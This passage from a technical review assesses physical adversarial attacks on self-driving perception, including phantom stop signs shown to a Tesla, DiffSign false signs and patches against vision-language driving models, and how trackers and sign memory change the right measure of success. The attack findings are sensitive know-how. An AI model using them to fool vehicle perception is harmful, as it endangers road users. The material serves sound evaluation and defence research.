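| Tesla Model X (2020) | 0.42 s | Detected the false stop sign reliably |

The Tesla figure is the exposure at which detection became reliable, so shorter exposures may sometimes have worked. The Mobileye times fall within the 0.07 to 0.2 seconds that published trackers take to confirm a new track. The Tesla needed somewhat longer, but an attack that succeeds for 0.42 seconds of a ten-second clip has a per-frame success rate of only 4%.

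In a road demonstration, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (*Demo*, 2021) inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement, played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, and approached in a Tesla with Autopilot engaged. The car stopped. The sign had left the screen before the car could have come to rest, so the software must have kept responding to the sign after it disappeared. In a separate test, an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road made the Tesla slow from 18 to 14 mph.

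The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that these images had no depth, but it relied on the camera. In the OpenPilot simulation, the independent sensor had to detect a real car that the camera had misplaced, whereas here the Tesla would have had to use its other sensors to reject a hazard that the camera reported. Ben Nassi told Wired that a system that ignores whatever its other sensors can't confirm would probably cause some accidents. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-taxi company Cruise, replied that the problem was already solved in cars with lidar, but the researchers had not tested any.

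These results are for hardware and software from 2019 and 2020, and for images of real signs and people, which a detector is supposed to recognise. They show how long a convincing image must last. An adversarial pattern that flickers in and out of detection would have to last longer.

### A newer test of false signs

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested patterns of that second kind on production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but detectors classify as road signs. Two of the researchers also worked on the four-car study.

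They drove two cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each scenario, with the pictures either straight ahead or off to the side. A passenger in the back seat watched the car's displays for a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. After each run they took the car away from the site and made sure its memory had cleared, because a sign stored in one run could have counted as a success in the next. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

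The contrast with 6.67% for hiding attacks is consistent with location-based memory, but memory may not be the main cause. DiffSign transfers between detectors far better than older attacks do. In digital tests on eight detectors, its false stop signs succeeded in 82.7% of images on average, while SIB's succeeded in 17.0%. A pattern that strong would probably pass a tracker's birth threshold even on a car without memory. The two studies also used different cars and signs. A fair comparison would test hiding and appearing attacks with equal per-frame success on the same car, which neither study did.

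Some of the pictures may also have looked like signs to people. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% said that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign of the target type, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

Getting a false sign onto the dashboard is easier than making the car stop. Ma and colleagues also tested false stop signs in the CARLA simulator, ten times each. The car stopped every time for DiffSign and never for SIB or two versions of another older attack. They attribute the difference to range. In an outdoor comparison using YOLOv3, the detector recognised DiffSign's picture from as far as 30 metres, but SIB's only from about 15. A moment of success may be enough to put a false sign into memory, but the car will brake only if that moment comes early enough.

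### Limits of testing from outside

Each drive past a sign gives one yes-or-no result. At 20 frames per second, the three runs for each combination in the four-car study would have covered more than 1,300 camera frames, but the dashboard showed only three results. For speed limit signs, the result appeared only as the car passed, so it didn't show whether the camera had detected the sign from 40 metres away, from 5 metres, or throughout the approach. The tests therefore can't give a per-frame success rate for any production car, and without one they can't show how much its tracker or memory reduced the harm.

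More repetitions would help, but they are slow. Testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, because the researchers had to circle back and change the patterns by hand. They estimate that 30 repetitions would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change enough to affect the results.

The causes are also unknown. Patterns that had transferred to fewer than half of test cases in the original papers fooled C2's stop-sign function, which suggests that the function is more fragile than some academic detectors. Wang and colleagues speculate that the manufacturer tuned it to avoid false alarms or still uses an older model. They withheld the cars' identities as part of their disclosure agreement with the manufacturers, so other researchers can't check whether a software update has since changed the result.

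Both recent studies scored only what the driver sees on a display, not whether a production car failed to brake or braked unnecessarily. The evidence on braking comes from the Ben-Gurion demonstrations on the Tesla, which involved only false objects.

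## Measuring attacks by tracks instead of frames

Two hypothetical 100-frame sequences show the same car, and in each, a patch hides the car from the detector in 80 frames. In the scattered sequence, the detector repeatedly misses the car for four frames and then finds it for one. In the continuous sequence, it misses the car in frames 1 to 80 and finds it in the last 20. The attack's per-frame success rate is 80% in both.

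Suppose the tracker already has a confirmed track of the car, keeps reporting that track when detections are missing, and uses Apollo's settings of H = 4 and R = 6. In the scattered sequence, it never loses the track. In the continuous sequence, it deletes the track in frame 6 and confirms a new one in frame 84, so it has no confirmed track for 78 frames, or 3.9 seconds at 20 frames per second. With R = 60, it has no confirmed track for only 24 frames.

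If the tracker has no track at the start, the scattered sequence does more harm. The detector never finds the car four times in a row, so the tracker never creates a track. In the continuous sequence, the tracker creates one in frame 84. A score for attacks should distinguish these cases, but most current scores distinguish only some of them.

### Scores for systems that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that some production cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it, and designed two scores for such systems, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Suppose the detector can first find an unaltered sign at distance d, and the software must detect the sign for at least t seconds to store it. At speed v, the car covers v × t metres in that time, so the software has d / (v × t) chances to store the sign during the approach. A hiding attack has to succeed at every one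 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that it does is the product of the separate success rates.

Researchers usually measure success in n equal distance bands, each of which contains d / (n × v × t) chances. SysHA uses the band's average per-frame success rate, f, for all of them:

- SysHA = f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k, with k = d / (n × v × t)
- SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^k × (1 − f₂)^k × … × (1 − fₙ)^k

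SysAA is the probability of succeeding at least once. In the earlier example of five chances at 50% each, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 96.9%. SysAA is never lower than SysHA when their per-frame rates are equal, because succeeding every time includes succeeding at least once.

Wang and colleagues used SysHA to rescore printed versions of three hiding attacks, each against the detector it was made for. They don't know how long a real car needs to store a sign, so they averaged the score over 20 storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

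| Frames in which the attack hid the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average of the six bands | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The new scores also change which attacks look worthwhile. Per frame, the hiding version of SIB succeeds about three times as often as the appearing version, but by the new scores the appearing version is ahead, at 87.6% against 45.1%. Nesting a close-range pattern inside a long-range one raised RP2's per-frame success as an appearing attack by 22 percentage points, but raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

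SysHA has an advantage over a per-frame average because success at distances where the detector would miss the sign anyway can't inflate it. YOLOv2 never detects the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so RP2's near-perfect success rates there don't help an attacker. Those rates raise the per-frame average from 35% to 56.8%, but they can't raise SysHA, because it multiplies the rates together and none exceeds 100%.

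The exact values are less reliable. Applying the formula directly to RP2's rates at 30 mph gives practically 0% if the car needs 0.05 seconds to store the sign, 0.65% if it needs 0.37 seconds, and 15% if it needs a full second. The published 6.6% is an average over that range, and nobody has measured where real cars fall within it.

The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because a badly printed or poorly lit patch will probably fail throughout an approach. In the example with five chances at 50%, if the attack works throughout half the approaches and never in the rest, the hiding and appearing attacks both succeed 50% of the time. For SIB at 30 mph with a storage time of 0.37 seconds, multiplying the six rates gives 39%, but the actual success rate could be anywhere from 22% to 57%, depending on how its failures coincide. When success in one band makes success in the next more likely,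 SysHA tends to understate the success of hiding attacks and SysAA tends to overstate that of appearing attacks.

A bigger problem is that SysHA uses a band's average per-frame rate as the probability of hiding the sign for the whole band. At 30 mph, the car crosses a 5-metre band in about seven frames at 20 frames per second. Suppose the patch has an independent 80% chance of hiding the sign in each frame. SysHA then assigns an 80% chance of success for the band, regardless of how many detections the software needs to store the sign. If one detection is enough, the patch must hide the sign in all seven frames, which has a probability of 21%. If the software needs four detections in a row, the patch succeeds 99.5% of the time.

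The two 100-frame sequences show the same weakness. If we divide each into five one-second parts and assume a storage time of one second, the scattered sequence has a SysHA of 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the continuous one has a SysHA of 0 because its last part contains no hidden frames. The score of 0 is right, since the car has a full second to store the object. The score of 33% is wrong under either storage rule, because the scattered attack always fails if one detection is enough and always works if the software needs four in a row.

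SysHA also treats all distances as equally important. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so detecting a stop sign at 5 metres is too late. If only the bands beyond 15 metres count, RP2's product at the 0.37-second storage time rises from 0.65% to 65%. But an unaltered sign scores 69% over the same bands, so the patch doesn't raise the score.

### What benchmark scores say about one car

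Tracking researchers already have scores for whole videos, and Wu and colleagues used three of them to evaluate their attacks. The oldest, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), subtracts errors from a perfect score:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false boxes + identity switches) / (appearances of real objects)

Each real object counts as one appearance in every frame in which it is present. IDF1, the score for consistent identities, pairs every real object with at most one tracker identity for the entire video, choosing the pairs that agree in the most frames:

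IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDTP is the number of reported boxes that agree with the pairing, IDFP is the number that don't, and IDFN is the number of real appearances the pairing doesn't cover.

HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) is the square root of detection accuracy times association accuracy. Detection accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total number of correct, missed and false boxes. Association accuracy is an average over the correct boxes. Each box's value is the number of frames in which its object and its assigned identity match, divided by the number of frames in which either appears. Researchers calculate HOTA at several levels of required overlap and average the results.

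The next table shows scores for the two sequences with H = 4, assuming that the coasting track stays exactly on the car. If the tracker deletes the track, it gives the car a new identity when it next picks it up. Under the rules of KITTI, a driving benchmark, this counts as an identity switch despite the gap between the two tracks.

| Sequence and starting state | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
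| Scattered, track at start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous, track at start, R = 6 | 21% | 28% | 18% |
| Continuous, track at start, R = 60 | 75% | 67% | 61% |
| Scattered, no track at start | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continuous, no track at start | 17% | 29% | 17% |

All three scores separate the cases well, but IDF1 gives one odd result. In the continuous sequence with R = 6, it is slightly higher when there is no track at the start, even though the tracker then follows the car for five fewer frames. When there is a track at the start, those five extra frames are assigned to a different identity, which lowers IDF1.

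The separation is this clear only because the video contains a single car. If there were 20 objects and the tracker followed the other 19 perfectly, the continuous attack with R = 6 would give a MOTA of 96.1%, an IDF1 of 97.8% and a HOTA of 97.5%. HOTA would still round to 97.5% if the tracker never listed the attacked car. The scores would also be the same whether the tracker lost the car 45 metres away or just before the braking point.

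False boxes can distort MOTA much more. They account for nearly all of Wu and colleagues' worst result, −772.60%, so it does not show whether the tracker lost the car ahead. Some of those boxes may not affect how a car drives. In a related test, one fixed pattern applied to every frame produced false boxes that YOLOv3 mostly labelled as birds and YOLOv4 as chairs. Software that tracks only vehicles would discard them, so the score depends on whether the researcher filters boxes by class before calculating it.

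False objects can also slow the tracker down, which the three scores don't measure. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) tested an attack that fills ByteTrack with phantom tracks. Under attack, tracking took 139.9 milliseconds without the paper's defence and 6.3 milliseconds with it. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, so without the defence the planner would receive even correct tracks too late.

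Even without an attack, trackers with similar HOTA scores can differ greatly in how they handle missing detections. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, gave seven trackers identical detections of pedestrians filmed from a mobile robot. Their HOTA scores ranged only from 24.3% to 29.7%. After one second without detections, SimpleTrack still reported the right person in the right place in 45.4% of gaps, and the researchers' own tracker did so in 37.0%. The other five did so in less than 1%.

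Part of that difference comes from the tuning. The researchers tuned each tracker for the highest HOTA and, where they could adjust coasting, lengthened it only until HOTA began to fall. A coasting track that drifts off its object counts as both a false box and a miss, so optimising HOTA can favour trackers that drop unmatched tracks early. Those trackers will look fragile in an attack test that hides objects for a second.

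### Runs, delays and absences

Other measures describe how long an error lasts. The simplest is the longest run of frames in which the attack succeeds, which is 4 for the scattered sequence and 80 for the continuous one. Anyone can compute it without running a tracker and compare it with a death threshold. Huang and colleagues used it for both detectors and trackers in their clothing tests.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) reports the longest run of consecutive successful frames, which it calls "persistence". The attacks targeted vision-language models, which take in camera images and describe in words what the car should do. The patches produced the unsafe advice in about 75% of frames, and the longest run averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. If successes were independent at that rate, the longest run in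 ten frames would average about five, so the successes were probably clustered.

The researchers conclude that filters requiring agreement over three to five frames would fail, but they sampled only 8 to 12 frames per approach, half a second apart. Seven consecutive samples cover about three seconds, and at 20 frames per second the camera takes nine more images between samples. The result shows that the bad advice kept recurring, but not that it caused the 60 consecutive failures that would delete a track under the two-second rule.

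Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) report no run lengths in a companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They found that patches made for one model fooled others in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. They treat those percentages as evidence of persistence and argue that the results undermine defences based on filtering over time. But a high percentage alone doesn't show persistence, since the scattered sequence has a higher one and no run longer than four frames.

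Time to failure is the time until the tracker first loses the object. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026) divides it by the length of the video. With a track at the start and R = 6, the result is 100% for the scattered sequence and 5% for the continuous one. This makes results from videos of different lengths hard to compare, since five good frames would be 0.5% of a 1,000-frame clip. Reporting the time in seconds is more useful for judging risk on the road.

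Time to failure records when a tracker first loses its target, which an average over frames leaves out. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, attacked a tracker for drones and lowered its success score, which is based on overlap with the target, from 65.0% to 8.2% on one set of videos. In some of the example videos, the tracker was already off target by the second frame, which the average score doesn't show. But time to failure ignores everything after the first loss, so a track that fails in frame 6 and returns in frame 7 gets the same score as one that fails in frame 6 and never returns.

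*MONCE Tracking Metrics* (2022) expresses the same idea as a curve showing the share of objects that a tracker follows without error for at least a given number of frames. A curve like this could show the effect of a long death threshold. For instance, a tracker might withstand nearly all half-second attacks but hardly any two-second ones.

Minimum frames to failure is the length of the shortest attack that succeeds. In the continuous sequence, hiding the car for 6 frames is enough with R = 6, and for 60 frames with R = 60. Tracker hijacking needed about three, because it also displaced a box. This measure suits attacks that the attacker can time, such as altering a video feed, better than printed patches, because the attacker can't choose which frames a patch works in. The researcher has to define failure first, since changing an identity usually takes fewer frames than removing an object.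 *Out of Sight, Out of Track* instead fixes the length of the attack at one or three frames and measures the damage. This shows whether an attack of that length is enough, but not whether a shorter one would also work.

The track-loss rate is the share of encounters in which the tracker loses an object it was following. It is easy to understand, but each encounter gives only one yes-or-no result, so a researcher needs 59 encounters without a loss to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

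Birth delay is the more useful measure for objects that the tracker hasn't yet confirmed. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a large driving dataset, defines a version of it as the time from an object's first appearance until the system first detects it. The paper also measures the longest gap in an object's track. If the system never tracks an object, both measures equal the object's whole time in view, so an attack that prevents a track from forming gets the worst possible value. The paper adds these measures because many short breaks in a track may be more acceptable for a self-driving car than missing an object for several seconds.

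*nuScenes* averages both times over all objects, which dilutes the effect on a single target. If one car among 20 well-tracked ones is missing for 3.9 seconds, the average rises by 0.2 seconds. An attack study should therefore report the value for the attacked object separately.

*Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) measures the average length, in seconds, of an unbroken stretch of correct tracking. The next table includes this measure, counted in frames.

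| Measure, in frames (H = 4, R = 6) | Scattered, track at start | Continuous, track at start | Scattered, no track | Continuous, no track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of hidden frames | 4 | 80 | 4 | 80 |
| Tracked before first loss | All 100 | 5 | – | – |
| Birth delay | – | – | All 100 | 83 |
| Longest absence | 0 | 78 | 100 | 83 |
| Average unbroken stretch | 100 | 11 | None | 17 |

The average stretch length is misleading in the continuous sequence. It is higher when the tracker starts without a track, because there is no five-frame stretch at the beginning to lower the average. Objects that the tracker never follows contribute no stretches, so an attack could keep the tracker from ever following half the cars without lowering the average.

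The longest absence is the best single measure of a hiding attack. It covers both starting states, it converts directly into seconds without information, and other objects in view don't dilute it if the researcher reports it for the target. It still depends entirely on the tracker's settings, and several shorter absences in a row can also do harm. In Huang and colleagues' tests on DeepSORT, one clothing pattern broke the tracks more often, but the other caused the longer absence. Identity switches hardly differed, at 1.7 and 1.8. A researcher who reported only one of these three measures could have concluded that either pattern was the stronger attack, or that the two were about equal.

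For an appearing attack, the matching measures are how long the attack takes to create a false track, how long that track lasts, and whether it lies in the car's path.

### What an attack study should report

The most useful thing a study can publish is the outcome of every frame in order. With the time, box, class and confidence score of each detection, other researchers can test the same attack on any tracker and calculate any of the scores above. The confidence score matters because ByteTrack can continue a track with low-confidence boxes that other trackers would ignore. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados similarly give every tracker the same detections so that differences in the results come from the trackers alone.

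The study should also state the tracker's settings: H, R, the frame rate, whether matches must be consecutive, and the code version. It should say whether the tracker reports coasting tracks or only keeps them internally. In Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados' test, the Fast-Poly tracker kept reporting the person correctly through only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, but it restored the old identity after 78.9% of them. The first figure matters to a car that has to brake during the gap, and the second to an operator following one person through a crowd.

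The scoring code needs the same care. The two researchers found that the official code for their dataset used the wrong height when calculating the overlap of 3D boxes, which inflated the scores. Their corrected results can't be compared with the public leaderboard.

Each attack needs testing against both a confirmed track and an object the tracker has never listed. For the confirmed track, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados require half a second of continuous detections before a gap, which gives the tracker time to estimate the person's motion.

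Results for a single pair of thresholds can be misleading, so a study should repeat the calculation for a range of H and R. This takes almost no extra work once the frame-by-frame outcomes exist. The next table gives the results for the two sequences, using the thresholds of the trackers described earlier and assuming that every tracker reports coasting tracks.

| Frames without a confirmed track | Scattered, track at start | Continuous, track at start | Scattered, no track | Continuous, no track |
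|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT's thresholds (H = 4, R = 2) | 99 | 82 | 100 | 83 |
| Autoware.AI (H = 3, R = 5) | 0 | 78 | 100 | 82 |
| Baidu Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) | 0 | 78 | 100 | 83 |
| DeepSORT (H = 3, R = 31) | 0 | 52 | 100 | 82 |
| Jia and colleagues (H = 6, R = 60) | 0 | 26 | 100 | 85 |

With SORT's thresholds, the scattered attack is the more harmful of the two, even against an established track. Raising R from 2 to 5 makes the scattered attack harmless. The two attacks would rank in opposite orders in a study that used only SORT and one that used only Apollo.

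Testing the unaltered object as a baseline shows how much of the damage is due to the attack. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which introduced FTE, includes this baseline in its per-frame rate for hiding attacks by counting a frame as a success only if the detector finds the unaltered object and misses the altered one. Applied to the nine-band recordings of RP2, this rule would lower the sticker's success rate from 71.2% to at most 12%, because YOLOv2 misses the unaltered sign in so many of the same places. The rate is still taken over every camera frame, so filming more of the road where the sign is undetectable would lower it further. The tracker should also be run on the baseline, since trackers lose some objects without any attack.

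Results by distance show whether the attack works where it can affect the outcome. Fernandez and colleagues' 2026 study reports that its patches failed beyond about 30 metres and within 5 metres, and that their success rate peaked at 88.9% at 15 metres for one model in the crosswalk test. Studies should report speed alongside distance, because speed determines the braking point and the number of frames in each distance band.

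Finally, the error bars should reflect the number of approaches. Neighbouring frames look alike, so 300 frames from three drives are closer to three independent results than to 300. Fernandez and colleagues used a statistical method that accounts for correlation between frames of the same trial, and Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados calculated their intervals by resampling whole sequences.

### Why per-frame rates are worth keeping

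The per-frame rate is still useful because it doesn't depend on a tracker. Researchers can compare a patch from 2018 with one from 2026 on the same detector and images, even if everyone has since changed trackers. In contrast, a track-loss rate measured on SORT can't be converted into one for Apollo. Comparing per-frame rates can mislead when they were measured at different distances or viewing angles, but using the same set of images solves that problem.

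Per-frame rates are also quick and cheap to measure. A researcher can test a pattern on thousands of separate pictures in an afternoon, without video, a simulator or a car, and discard the weak patterns before running slower tests. Someone repairing a detector also needs to know which images it fails on, and a score computed from a tracker's output obscures that. A tracker with a long memory could hide severe damage to the detector until the first object without an existing track appears.

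Wang and colleagues criticise the per-frame average more strongly than most, but they too write that they do not mean to deny its value. They say they designed SysHA and SysAA to find out how much a car's memory changes the results. Both scores take per-frame rates as input.

The average is a poor final result mainly because it discards the order of the frames. Researchers who calculate it from video have already recorded whether the attack worked in each frame, so they could publish that list with the percentage without running more experiments.
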